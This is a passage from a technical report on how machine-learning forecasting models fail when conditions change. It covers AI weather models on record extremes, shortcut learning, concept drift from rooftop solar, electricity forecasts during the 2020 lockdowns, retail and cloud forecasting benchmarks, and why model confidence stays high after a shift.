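The reduced training data still contained very low pressures in storms outside the tropics, but these did not help, probably because such storms develop through different physical processes. Strong cyclones from another ocean did help, since versions trained without strong storms from just one region, either the North Atlantic or the Western Pacific, forecast intensification for every storm tested in that region, though generally with less skill than the full version. Whether a forecast counts as extrapolation therefore depends on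 whether the training data contain events that develop similarly, and the range of each variable taken separately is a poor guide to this.

Researchers disagree about how badly the leading AI weather models extrapolate. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared three of them with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European weather centre ECMWF. They examined heat, cold and wind that broke the local record for 1979 to 2017. The AI models were mostly more accurate than HRES overall but less accurate on the records, and the further a temperature exceeded the heat record, the more they underestimated it. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

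*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, October 2026) and *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, October 2026) dispute that conclusion. The AI models in the earlier comparison minimized squared error, so they forecast an average. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 38 °C or 42 °C and the record is 41 °C. The ideal average forecast is 40 °C, which is 2 °C too low whenever the record is broken. HRES is a single simulation, so it can forecast 42 °C. Zhang and colleagues partly anticipated this problem by also examining cases in which the forecast broke the record, whether or not the actual weather did. HRES still did better, but this test also compared an average with a single simulation.

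Wessel and colleagues instead compared ensemble forecasts for 2022, which give many possible outcomes. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for Google's WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction cut the physics-based ensemble's share to between 9% and 16%, but the AI models still gave better probabilities for extreme heat. Van Velthoven and colleagues also found that AI ensembles did better on heat and cold records, with mixed results for wind. Much of the advantage on heat came from giving low probabilities to records that did not occur, and the study had only 28 heat readings at the most extreme threshold.

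These results are evidence against a general claim that AI models can't forecast beyond a local record, but they don't refute the cyclone experiment. As Van Velthoven and colleagues point out, a new record in one place may resemble weather the model has seen elsewhere, whereas Sun and colleagues removed similar storms everywhere from the training data. Averaging doesn't explain the cyclone result, because the full version of FourCastNet was trained in the same way and did forecast Category 5 pressures.

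### Shortcuts and underspecification

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the outcome in the training data but fails elsewhere. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that was trained on few images of cows on beaches and labels one an orca because of the background. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) makes the general point that many models may do well on test data that resemble the training data, but only some have learned the intended solution.

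Sometimes a model has to use a shortcut to perform as well as possible on its training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected a doctor's judgement, so using them improved accuracy. But they would be missing in a clinic that used the classifier to help make that judgement.

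In other cases the training data simply do not determine which cue the model should use. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification: one training procedure can return many models that score equally well on test data but behave differently elsewhere. Suppose the winter forecaster receives the temperature in the town and on a nearby hilltop, which is always 3 °C colder in the training data:

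$$f(x) = b + w_1 x_{\text{town}} + w_2 x_{\text{hill}} .$$

If only the town's temperature affects the load, the correct weights are $w_1=-2$ and $w_2=0$. But any pair that adds up to −2 fits the training data equally well, once $b$ is adjusted. If the engineers centre both inputs on their averages before training, the two weights receive identical updates, and the difference between them stays at its random starting value. One morning cold air settles in the valley, and the hilltop is 7 °C warmer than the town instead of 3 °C colder. The correct weights still give the right forecast. Weights of −1 and −1 give an error of 10 MW, and weights of 0 and −2 give an error of 20 MW.

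D'Amour and colleagues looked for this effect in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. They trained each system repeatedly, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. Scores on ordinary test data hardly changed, but scores on tests of the models' behaviour under other conditions varied widely. The retrained copies did not all share the same defect, so an unavoidable shortcut cannot be the whole explanation. The three PatchTST runs of Windmann and colleagues follow the same pattern, with nearly equal errors on clean data but very different losses under sensor faults.

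Models with higher accuracy on familiar data usually have higher accuracy on shifted data too, which for several years suggested that harmful shortcuts were rare. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed that this overall pattern can hide large groups of cases where the reverse is true. They trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from four collections and tested them on a fifth. Over the whole fifth collection, the correlation between familiar and new accuracy was 0.86. They then used an algorithm to find images on which the relation reversed. It selected 55,000 of the 71,433 images, and on these the correlation was −0.60. For example, models that were better overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions (disease of the lung lining).

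A search for a reversed relation might find one by chance, so the researchers chose the images with one group of models and checked the result on another. Random selections of images kept the positive correlation. In a set of drawings and photographs, the largest subset with a reversed relation was only 6% of the data. Jarvis quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, a co-author of the study, as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of new data. The correlations support only a weaker claim, that models with better average accuracy *tended* to do worse on those images. The accuracy lost on the 55,000 images must also have been fairly small compared with the gains on the rest, because the overall correlation stayed so strongly positive.

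### Rooftop solar and concept drift

In concept drift, even a model that had learned the old relation perfectly would be wrong. At the first substation, where rooftop solar cut the June noon load by 15 MW, the load is now consumption minus the panels' output. *Season-Independent PV Disaggregation Using Multi-Scale Net Load Temporal Feature Extraction* (2025) notes that many household meters record only this net figure. The operator therefore can't see consumption and solar output separately.

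Suppose the average noon load on a 25 °C day fell from 60 MW to 45 MW. A model fitted to data from before the drop still forecasts 60 MW, whether that data covers one summer or twenty. The forecast is 15 MW too high, the same error that the faulty meter caused, but here the engineers have no instrument to repair.

Old data can make a forecast worse once new data arrive. If the training set contains nine old noon hours for every new one, the forecast that minimizes squared error is $0.9 \times 60 + 0.1 \times 45 = 58.5$ MW, still 13.5 MW too high for the new hours. Discarding the old hours removes that error but leaves fewer examples to learn from.

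Another remedy is to add the missing input. *Solar Photovoltaic Assessment with Large Language Model* (2025) compares two networks that differ only in their inputs, using hourly data from homes in Houston with simulated solar output added to some of the series. One network received only past net load, which tends to produce large errors around noon. The other also received past solar output and a simple forecast of it, and its errors were steadier. Whether a model faces concept drift therefore depends on its inputs. The load at a given temperature has changed, but it may not have changed once sunshine and the number of panels are also taken into account. The missing input can be hard to get, though. *Inferring Behind-the-Meter Demand Components from Net Load via Inverse Optimization* (2024) describes home batteries and electric cars that respond to electricity prices in ways the operator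 cannot see, and warns that existing demand models may fail as these become more common.

### What theory can guarantee

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a limit on how much worse a model can do on new data. It applies to models that give yes-or-no answers, such as whether an overload will occur. For any model $h$ in a chosen class, such as all linear classifiers,

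$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}}(h) \le \varepsilon_{\text{old}}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d + \lambda .$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of wrong answers. Two models from the class may disagree at different rates on old and new inputs, and the distance $d$ is twice the largest such difference over all pairs. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of old error and new error that any single model in the class can reach.

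To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the model that reaches $\lambda$. On new data, the error rate of $h$ is at most the error rate of $h^*$ plus the rate at which the two models disagree. That disagreement rate is at most $d/2$ higher than on old data. On old data, it is at most the sum of the two models' error rates, because they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these limits gives the bound. With an old error of 5%, a $d/2$ of 10 percentage points and a $\lambda$ of 4 points, the new error is at most 19%. The actual error could be much lower, because the bound gives only a maximum.

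Engineers can estimate $d$ without knowing any new outcomes, by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. They can't estimate $\lambda$ that way, and concept drift can show up only in $\lambda$. Suppose the inputs look exactly as before, but the right answer has flipped in 20% of hours. Then $d$ is zero, and the error on the old data may still be 5%. But any single model must be wrong about each of those hours either before or after the change, so $\lambda$ is at least 20%. No model in the class can remove this term, but adding an input, such as the number of solar panels, might shrink it.

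The bound rarely gives useful numbers in practice and is more useful for showing which quantities matter. Estimating $d$ from samples adds another term to the bound. For a linear classifier with ten inputs and 10,000 examples from each period, that term alone is about 60 percentage points at 95% confidence, according to the published formula.

*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) gives a more reassuring theorem for small covariate shifts. If a model's error rate is within 5 percentage points of the best available, it will stay within 10 points of the best after the shift. But the shift has to be tiny, about the size of a change in one group's share of the data from 50% to 52.5%. The 10 points are also measured from the best error rate available after the shift, which may be higher than before.

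### The study behind the 91% figure

How often do models get worse with time? The most quoted answer comes from Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. They applied four standard kinds of model (a linear regression, a random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network) to 32 datasets, which made 128 pairs. For each pair they simulated 20,000 deployments. Each simulation trained a model on one year of data up to a random date, then measured its error on data from some time later. The result was the ratio

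$$E_{\text{rel}}(\Delta t) = \frac{\text{MSE}(t_0+\Delta t)}{\text{MSE}(t_0)},$$

where $t_0$ is the end of training and $\Delta t$ is the model's age.

Vela and colleagues found that performance degraded with age in 91% of the pairs, or about 116 of the 128. They don't say how much the error had to increase, or within what time, for a pair to count as degraded. In some pairs the error rose slowly, while in others it stayed low for a year or more and then jumped. In some, the typical error hardly changed but the spread of errors grew. Other pairs stayed accurate for several years. On one dataset, a neural network broke down after about a year, while the linear model trained on the same data remained accurate.

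Of the 32 datasets, fifteen concerned flight delays at US airports, eleven share prices, four hospital waiting times and two the weather in Basel, so they do not represent business as a whole. Vela and colleagues kept only models that predicted well at first. They also excluded series with abrupt changes, which probably made the failures look milder than they would be in practice. On the other hand, they did not retrain the simulated models as they aged, which many companies would do.

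A trained model is a fixed function, so its expected error can change only if the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes changes. If drift means any such change, Vela and colleagues go too far in treating ageing as separate from drift. They screened their datasets for sudden jumps in the outcome, but that would not rule out seasonal patterns or gradual changes in the other variables. Some errors rose and fell on a yearly cycle, even where the outcome showed no visible seasonal pattern. The experiment does establish that the same change in the data can ruin one model and leave another almost unharmed.

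Company blogs have overgeneralized the figure. NannyML's *91% of ML Models Degrade in Time* (2023) correctly refers in its text to 91% of the researchers' own models, but its headline omits that limit. By July 2026, Delos Intelligence's *AI Model Drift* (2026) claimed that 91% of enterprise models suffer significant loss of accuracy within 12 months of deployment, usually unnoticed. It credits the number to a different company, but the matching figure suggests that it came from the 2022 study. That study supports none of the additions, because it did not sample enterprise models, set a threshold for significant loss, count failures within a year or examine whether anyone noticed them.

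### Whether more training data removes the problem

More varied data can prevent failures from the first two mechanisms if it contains the right cases. A single summer of data would rule out the straight line at the substation, and a few mornings with a warm hilltop would separate the two temperature weights. Storms from other oceans supplied the missing cases for FourCastNet. This is one argument for time-series foundation models. *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) presents experiments that support pretraining larger ones. *A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned In-Context Time Series Tasks* (2026) reports a test on fields absent from the model's training data. The model did best when its input included a few example series from those fields, which suggests that a model can adapt to a moderate shift without retraining.

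The evidence that foundation models don't fully solve this problem comes mostly from breaking down their average results. *Severe but Harmless* (2026) reviews results in which Chronos-2 matched or beat its rivals on ten transport datasets, while foundation models failed on cloud computing workloads. In traffic speed forecasts, the average error was 3 miles per hour, but errors were nearly 11 when traffic moved from one regime to another. Public pretraining collections also contain exact copies of standard test series, so some good scores may come from data the model had already seen.

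Models trained at large scale also rely on shortcuts. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested a model that answers questions about images, using pictures that showed an object's usual surroundings without the object. The model wrongly reported that the object was present in 56% to 65% of cases. Further training aimed at this fault cut the rate to between 12% and 23%. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) found that training two such models on a wider variety of misleading cues improved their answers on new kinds of cue. Their accuracy on ordinary images fell, perhaps because background cues are often right.

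Concept drift is harder to fix with data. A model pretrained on regions that already have many solar panels may have learned what a midday dip in load looks like, and it could recognise one in the substation's recent readings. That works only if the change has happened somewhere before and shows up in the inputs. When households respond to a tariff that no region has tried, even a very large archive contains no example of the new relation between the inputs and load.

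## Industrial forecasts that went wrong when conditions changed

In spring 2020, governments closed shops, offices and factories within days, and the relation between calendar, weather and electricity demand changed almost overnight. Electricity companies had trained their forecasting models on records that contained no comparable period.

Evidence about these failures comes from operational records and retrospective tests. Operational records show the errors in forecasts that an organisation issued, after any corrections by its staff. Retrospective tests run models on old data. They can compare many models fairly, but their designers already know what happened and can choose methods that suit the outcome.

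### French electricity demand in the first lockdown

In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) tested forecasts of the country's total load. They started from a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds together a curve for temperature, another for the time of year, and terms for the type of day and for the load one day and one week earlier. They fitted 48 of these models, one for each half-hour of the day, to data from January 2012 to August 2019. All three work at EDF, the main French electricity supplier, which uses GAMs as its leading forecasting tool.

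From September 2019 to mid-March 2020, the load forecasts were off by an average of 1.39%. In the first month of lockdown, the average error rose to 4.83%, and the model repeatedly overestimated the load. Its inputs included the previous day's load, but this did not fully correct the error because the model had learned how load usually changes from one day of the week to the next, including the rise when work resumes on Monday. Under lockdown, every day's load resembled a Saturday's, so the usual Monday rise did not occur.

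The test slightly overstates the accuracy of all the models, because they used actual temperatures instead of temperature forecasts. But the failure in operation was about as large. Obst and colleagues report that GAMs in France usually had errors of around 1%, but that these rose to around 5% in the first weeks of lockdown and experts had to correct the forecasts.

The best single repair kept the shape of each effect and let its size change. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity that moves over time, multiplies each effect by a number $\theta$ and corrects that number after every observation. With only one effect $f$, the correction is

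$$\hat\theta_{t+1} = \hat\theta_t + \frac{P f}{f^2 P + \sigma^2}\,\bigl(y_t - \hat\theta_t f\bigr),$$

where $y_t$ is the actual load, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the load, and $P$ is the variance of the current estimate of $\theta$. Suppose $f$ is 100 MW, $\theta$ is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 MW. The forecast is 100 MW, but the load comes in at 90 MW. If years of stable data have pinned $\theta$ down to within half a percent, the next forecast is 99.4 MW, because the filter treats nearly all of the miss as noise. If the standard deviation of $\theta$ is 10%, the next forecast is 90.4 MW.

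After a long stable period, the filter therefore adapts slowly to a sudden change. Obst and colleagues addressed this by raising $P$ sharply on the first day of lockdown, which they call a break. The table gives the average percentage error of several versions.

| Model | Sept 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GAM | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
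| Kalman filter without a break | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Kalman filter with a break | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| GAM fine-tuned on lockdown data | – | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| GAM with a correction from Italy | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| GAM that treats every day as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Weighted mix of the models | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

Fine-tuning restarts training from the old parameters and takes a limited number of small steps on the new data. It was almost as accurate as the filter with a break, but both methods need some days of lockdown data. For the first days, Obst and colleagues used data from Italy, which had locked down a week earlier. They measured how the parameters of an Italian model had to change, scaled the changes to the size of French demand and added them to the French model. Over the first two days, this version had a typical error of 1,984 MW, compared with 3,005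 MW for the standard GAM and 2,674 MW for the filter with a break. Later it became the least accurate of the adapted models, because Italian demand recovered sooner than French demand.

The Saturday model was poor on its own, but including it cut the mix's error from 3.01% to 2.54% because it forecast too little in the first month, when most of the other models forecast too much.

By the second period the adaptive models were nearly back to their old accuracy. Adaptation was not the only reason, since the standard GAM's error also fell, from 4.83% to 3.12%, probably in part because demand was returning to normal. The break also required someone to supply the date. That was easy in March 2020, but rooftop solar panels are added gradually, and an operator may not know when the filter's old estimates no longer hold. Without the date, the filter's error in the first month was 3.66%, still nearly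 three times its earlier level.

### What the grid operators recorded

PJM runs the power grid in parts of the US Mid-Atlantic and Midwest. According to T&D World's *PJM Interconnection Likens COVID-19 Demand Impact to a Snow Day*, it would normally have expected a load of about 100,000 MW on Monday 16 March 2020. PJM lowered the forecast to about 94,500 MW, and the actual load was about 95,500 MW. The correction went slightly too far, but it reduced the error from nearly 5% to about 1%. PJM's models had no input for social distancing, and staff expected them to adjust to the new pattern only gradually.

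PJM's *2020 in Review* explains how the forecasters refined such corrections. They reran the traditional models for past days using the actual weather, then compared the results with the real load. This removed errors in the weather forecast, so the remaining difference mostly reflected the change in people's behaviour. New York's grid operator built a separate model instead. *Forecasting and Operation Challenges Under Coronavirus Conditions* (slides by Alonge and Edelson, 2020) compares the errors of the operator's usual production model with those of a "COVID model", and lists extra rounds of training among the operator's responses.

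NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, reported that its demand forecasts met their error target in April and May 2020, but it listed the target as missed in its report on the whole quarter from April to June. NESO tracks this measure monthly, so it presumably missed the target in June. In August the average error was 510 MW against a benchmark of 447 MW, according to Current±'s *National Grid ESO fails to hit benchmarks*. August had the most demanding target of the year because demand in that month had been easy to forecast in the previous three years, but in 2020 the pandemic had disrupted holiday plans.

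The British forecasts did better under the strict lockdown than during the partial return to normal. This may be because a strict lockdown makes one day much like the next, so recent load is a good guide, while a gradual reopening changes behaviour every week or two. Even with good forecasts, keeping supply and demand in balance cost £122 million in April, against a benchmark of £67 million, and £161 million in May, against a benchmark of £48.4 million.

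A model that adapts quickly to a temporary change can forecast badly once the change ends. RTO Insider's *PJM Staff Ponder Pandemic Effect on Load Forecast* reports that PJM tried to stop its near-term algorithm from using data from the pandemic period. Lockdown data are useful for forecasting the next day of a lockdown but misleading once offices reopen, and load data alone do not show how long the change will last.

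PJM's later forecast errors are low. The average hourly error was 2.04% in September 2020 (Chen, 2020, *System Operations Report*) and 1.54% in March 2021 (Monzon, 2021, *System Operations Report*). These months are in different seasons, so the fall may partly reflect milder weather as well as better models. RTO Insider's *load forecast error* page gives an error of 1.17% for hourly peaks in November 2025. It also mentions a winter storm when load was overestimated and errors were relatively high, so low errors in an ordinary month do not guarantee low errors on extreme days.

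### Retail forecasts that were wrong without any change

*Beyond Model Ranking* (Nie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that forecasting models can make large errors from the start, though people usually blame changed conditions when a model does well in testing and badly in use. The researchers, who work at the Chinese retailer JD.com, assembled 31,213 series of daily product sales, each 89 days long. They chose series that, as a group, have a steady weekly pattern and no breaks in trend, so that they could rule out distribution shift as the cause of any bias they found.

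The table shows relative bias, which is total forecast sales minus total actual sales, divided by total actual sales. It covers a widely used tree-based model, trained once to minimize squared error and once to minimize absolute error, and a simple rule that combines recent sales with the trend in the product's category. The groups overlap because a product can have both uneven sales and many days with no sales.

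| Products | Squared error | Absolute error | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +3.5% | −8.8% | +3.3% |
| Steady sales | +2.2% | −3.0% | +3.1% |
| Lopsided sales, with occasional bursts | +6.1% | −18.5% | +4.5% |
| Many days without sales | +11.6% | −38.5% | +3.8% |
| Very uneven sales | +26.2% | −68.5% | +5.7% |

The first row shows a modest bias, but for products with very uneven sales, the same model forecasts either a quarter too much or less than a third of what customers buy.

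The underestimates come from training on absolute error. Nie and colleagues give the example of a product that sells nothing on nine days out of ten and 100 units on the tenth. Its mean daily sales are 10 units and its median is 0. Forecasting 0 every day gives an average absolute error of 10 units, while forecasting 10 gives $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 90 = 18$. Training on absolute error therefore favors a forecast of 0, and a shop that followed it would never stock the product. That forecast is correct by the measure used in training, so this part of the bias is a mismatch between the training target and what the shop needs.

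Nie and colleagues trace the 26% overestimate to pooling, in which one model serves all the products and its parameters become a compromise that suits none of the unusual groups. Squared error does not explain the overestimate, since it targets the mean, which is the right target for total sales. To test the pooling explanation, they trained a separate model for each group and, for comparison, separate models for random groups of the same sizes. Their measure of how far the groups' biases lie from the overall bias fell from 0.243 to 0.041 with the real groups, but was about 0.26 with the random ones. The average size of the errors hardly changed, from 46.8% of sales to 46.2%, so the usual accuracy score would not have revealed the bias or its reduction. Larger pooled models also lowered the bias measure, but only to 0.116.

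Nie and colleagues repeated the experiment on M5, a public collection of Walmart sales with 30,490 series, and again separate models removed nearly all of the uneven bias (0.422 to 0.036). The remedy worked less well with a neural network called NHiTS, where separate training lowered the measure only from 0.473 to 0.400. They also tried Chronos-Bolt, a pretrained forecaster, without further training. Its mean forecasts were within 1% of total sales, because an overestimate of 11% on products with steady sales cancelled an underestimate of 33% on those with very uneven sales.

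The paper refers to severe bias in deployed systems, but all of its measurements are retrospective, and the M5 test covers only one week. Some of the zero sales also reflect products being out of stock rather than a lack of demand.

A hidden bias of this kind can look like a failure caused by change. Suppose a shop sells only steady and very uneven products, and the squared-error model has the biases in the table. If uneven products make up 5% of sales, the total forecast is $0.95 \times 2.2 + 0.05 \times 26.2 = 3.4\%$ too high. If the shop expands its range and their share rises to 40%, the total forecast becomes 11.8% too high, even though customers' habits and the model's bias for each kind of product haven't changed.

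### Record heat and energy planning

Electricity forecasts use weather forecasts as inputs, so errors in forecast temperature cause errors in forecast load. At the imaginary substation with hot summers, load rises by 20 MW between 20 and 35 °C, or about 1.3 MW per degree. A heatwave 4 °C hotter than forecast therefore raises load roughly 5 MW above the forecast. Wind turbines shut down in very strong winds to prevent damage, so wind slightly stronger than forecast can cut output to zero when full output was expected.

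Two other findings by Zhang and colleagues on record-breaking weather matter to planners, whoever is right about how well AI weather models extrapolate. The gap between the AI models and the physics-based forecast was widest at short lead times, including the day-ahead forecasts that grids depend on, and narrowed beyond five days. The AI models also tended to miss the same records, perhaps because they share training data. Averaging several of them therefore protects an energy company less than it would if they missed different records.

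The ensemble comparison by Wessel and colleagues is more direct evidence about confidence, because an ensemble gives a probability for a record. Heat records in 2022 occurred 1.48 times as often as the European centre's physics-based ensemble predicted three days ahead. For WeatherNext 2 the ratio was 0.97, close to the ideal of 1. After a standard statistical correction, the physics-based ensemble predicted too many records, with a ratio of 0.72.

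Forecasts of the heatwave of 19 July 2022 give an example of such overconfidence. Four and a half days ahead, all the systems gave similar forecasts for London. As the day approached, the physics-based ensemble's range narrowed, indicating greater certainty, but around temperatures that were too low. Both 36 and 12 hours ahead, the actual temperature was above all 50 of its simulations. WeatherGen, another AI system, kept substantial probability near the true value. The AI models were not better everywhere, and in Brussels they at first forecast too much heat.

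The size of the AI models' advantage depends on which weather data the forecasts are scored against. Two standard reconstructions of the 2022 weather contain about 623,000 and 796,000 local heat records, and only 317,000 appear in both. The AI models were clearly ahead when scored against one reconstruction, but against the other, the physics-based ensemble gave better probabilities for records at some lead times. Wessel and colleagues therefore also checked the forecasts against thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations. On that test, WeatherNext 2's probabilities for records scored 10% to 19% better than the physics-based ensemble's.

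Even so, about half of the station records were hotter than every forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based one. That is much worse than on the gridded data, probably because a forecast for a cell about 25 kilometres wide smooths out local extremes. Planners for a particular city should give the station figures more weight.

This study uses the physics-based forecasts that the European centre ran in 2022. WeatherNext 2 came later, so its forecasts in the comparison are retrospective. Physics World reports that Zhang's team is now also testing probabilistic AI models. Neither group measured how the temperature errors would affect electricity load or what a missed temperature record would cost a grid.

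### Cloud computing load

Cloud providers forecast demand so they can add capacity before a rush and switch it off afterwards. New services appear and vanish quickly, often before they have produced enough data to train a model, which makes pretrained forecasters attractive. *Performance of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models on Cloud Data* (Toner, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested six of them on requests to run small programs on Huawei's cloud. The data were 50 series from four regions in China, each with a reading every five minutes for 30 days.

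According to Toner and colleagues, none of the six forecasters had been pretrained on cloud demand. Huawei's series, which were spiky and had a strong daily pattern, therefore differed from the training data even without any change in Huawei's data over time.

The table shows the errors for forecasts of the next eight hours. Each figure is the average absolute error divided by the error that a seasonal naive rule, which repeats the last 24 hours, made on the preceding data. This scaling makes busy and quiet series comparable.

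| Forecaster | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 | Region 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive rule | 1.88 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 1.30 |
| Linear model, refitted regularly | 1.99 | 1.55 | 1.15 | 1.58 |
| VisionTS | 1.97 | 1.71 | 1.43 | 1.42 |
| TTM | 2.28 | 2.40 | 1.94 | 2.37 |
| Moirai (small) | 2.66 | 3.64 | 2.68 | 2.61 |
| Chronos (tiny) | 5.62 | 4.34 | 2.81 | 2.85 |
| TimesFM | 5.75 | 5.06 | 3.47 | 2.67 |
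| Mamba4Cast | 5.62 | 6.72 | 3.99 | 3.92 |

The naive rule beat all six pretrained models in every region, at this horizon and the two others tested (two and a half hours and 28 hours). Toner and colleagues write that the linear model also beat all six, but in their own figures VisionTS did better than the linear model in five of the twelve comparisons. VisionTS was trained on photographs rather than time series, and it did well here by behaving like the naive rule. In the first region, the median correlation between its forecasts and the rule's was 0.9992.

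Some failures were erratic. Moirai produced a sensible forecast at one time step, a chaotic one five minutes later, and a sensible one again five minutes after that, although its input had hardly changed. In another example, three models missed an obvious daily cycle entirely. A fourth predicted the cycle but not the spike in demand, which is what a provider most needs to know about.

The test design gave the naive rule an advantage. The rule had the 24-hour period built in, while each model had to infer it from 520 readings, which covered about 43 hours, less than two full daily cycles. Toner and colleagues also removed highly random series before testing and used the smallest versions of Chronos and Moirai. A longer history might have helped the models find the cycle. These choices less easily explain forecasts that turn chaotic for a single step.

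Newer pretrained forecasters have done better on this kind of data. *CLOUDADV* (2026) tested Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5 on the memory and processor use of virtual machines and reports that both were competitive at every horizon without retraining. One likely reason is that some of these models have been trained on cloud data. The training collection listed in *Chronos-2* (2026) includes up to 100,000 series each from Alibaba's clusters, Microsoft's Azure and Google's Borg system.

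*Toto 2.0* (2026) is stronger evidence that a pretrained model can cope with unfamiliar fields. It trained a model only on synthetic series and on monitoring data from the software company Datadog, with no public forecasting data, and the model took first place on three benchmarks, including two general ones. *Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting* (2025) tested pretrained models on business processes, such as the handling of hospital bills. Without any training on the task, the models beat the simple baselines, except for some smaller, older models on one of the datasets, and the newest did best. Further training on the task usually helped but sometimes made the forecasts worse.

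The Huawei result still holds for the models Toner and colleagues tested, but it is a poor guide to the forecasting models available at the end of 2026. The seasonal naive rule takes almost no computing power to run, and a company can learn a good deal by checking whether a pretrained model beats it on the company's own data.

### Who publishes forecast errors

Grid operators are unusually open about their forecast errors. PJM's staff present the previous month's errors to a committee of its members, with a chart of the past 25 months. The *Monthly Incentives April 2025 Report* (2025) from NESO, Britain's operator, still has a section on demand forecasting. Public records like these are rare outside regulated industries.

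Some companies publish research on their forecasting. *Online Prediction System for Proactive Autoscaling* (2026), for example, describes a forecaster that Meta had deployed to adjust computing capacity. The papers from JD.com and Huawei test models on stored data, and neither includes an ongoing record of the forecasts the company acted on. A company also has more reason to write about a system that works than about one it switched off. The published cases can therefore show how forecasts fail, but not how often.

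Even the operators' average error figures can obscure a single bad day. If the error is 1% on 29 days of a month and 12% on one, the average is under 1.4%, which looks ordinary. The average also doesn't show how often the load fell outside the range the operator had planned for, so it can't show whether the stated confidence was justified.

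## Why predictive models stay confident when they are wrong

A deployed model computes both its answer and its confidence by applying a fixed function to the input, with no feedback on whether its earlier answers were right. In the purest form of concept drift, the inputs look the same as before and only the outcomes change, so the model's confidence cannot fall. Suppose a model is right in 90% of hours and its confidence is 90%, and then the right answer flips in a random 20% of hours. The model is now right in $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 74\%$ of hours, but its confidence is still 90%.

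Sensor faults and covariate shift change a model's inputs, so its confidence could fall in response. Whether it falls far enough depends on how the model calculates its confidence.

### A forecaster's interval after a shift

At the first substation, the 90% interval is the forecast plus or minus 16.4 MW, because past errors averaged zero with a standard deviation of 10 MW. Suppose a shift makes the load 20 MW higher than the forecast on average, while the scatter stays the same. The error $e$, the load minus the forecast, now has a mean of 20 MW. With $\Phi(z)$ for the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$, the coverage is

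$$P(-16.4 \le e \le 16.4) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{16.4-20}{10}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{-16.4-20}{10}\right) = \Phi(-0.36) - \Phi(-3.64) \approx 36\% .$$

The operator's screen still shows a 90% interval of plus or minus 16.4 MW because the calculation uses no new outcomes. An interval around the same forecast would need to be twice as wide, plus or minus 32.8 MW, to contain 90% of the new outcomes. The table gives the coverage for other biases.

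| Average error of the forecast | Coverage of the "90%" interval |
|---|---|
| 0 MW | 90% |
| 5 MW | 86% |
| 10 MW | 73% |
| 15 MW (the faulty meter, or the new solar panels at noon) | 55% |
| 20 MW | 36% |
| 30 MW | 9% |

A bias of 5 MW produces about 24 misses in a week of hourly forecasts. The operator should expect 17, so the excess is easy to overlook. A bias of 20 MW produces more than 100 misses, but no one will notice the problem without counting them.

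A forecaster that adjusts its interval to the input can do better, but some do worse. Take one that normalizes each window of past readings, as RevIN does, and forecasts an upper and a lower limit. With $s$ for the standard deviation of the window, and $g_{95}$ and $g_{5}$ for the two limits on the normalized scale, the width is

$$\text{width} = s\,(g_{95} - g_{5}) .$$

A meter that reads 15 MW too high throughout the window changes neither $s$ nor the normalized readings, so the interval's width stays the same. A meter that reads 40% low makes the interval 40% narrower. If the meter sticks for the whole window, the input contains the least information, but $s$ drops to nearly zero and the interval shrinks to almost nothing, which indicates the greatest certainty.

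### How a classifier's scores become probabilities

A neural network that sorts inputs into $K$ classes first computes a score $z_k$ for each class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}} .$$

The highest of these probabilities usually serves as the model's confidence. With two classes, only the difference $d$ between the scores matters, and the formula reduces to $1/(1+e^{-d})$. A difference of 2 gives 88%, 4 gives 98% and 10 gives 99.995%. The probabilities always add up to 1, so a network trained only to distinguish cats from dogs has to divide 100% between the two even when the photograph shows a lorry.

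Training usually minimizes the log loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct class. The loss is 0.105 at 90%, 0.010 at 99% and 0.001 at 99.9%. It reaches zero only at 100%, which would require an infinite difference between the model's scores for the classes.

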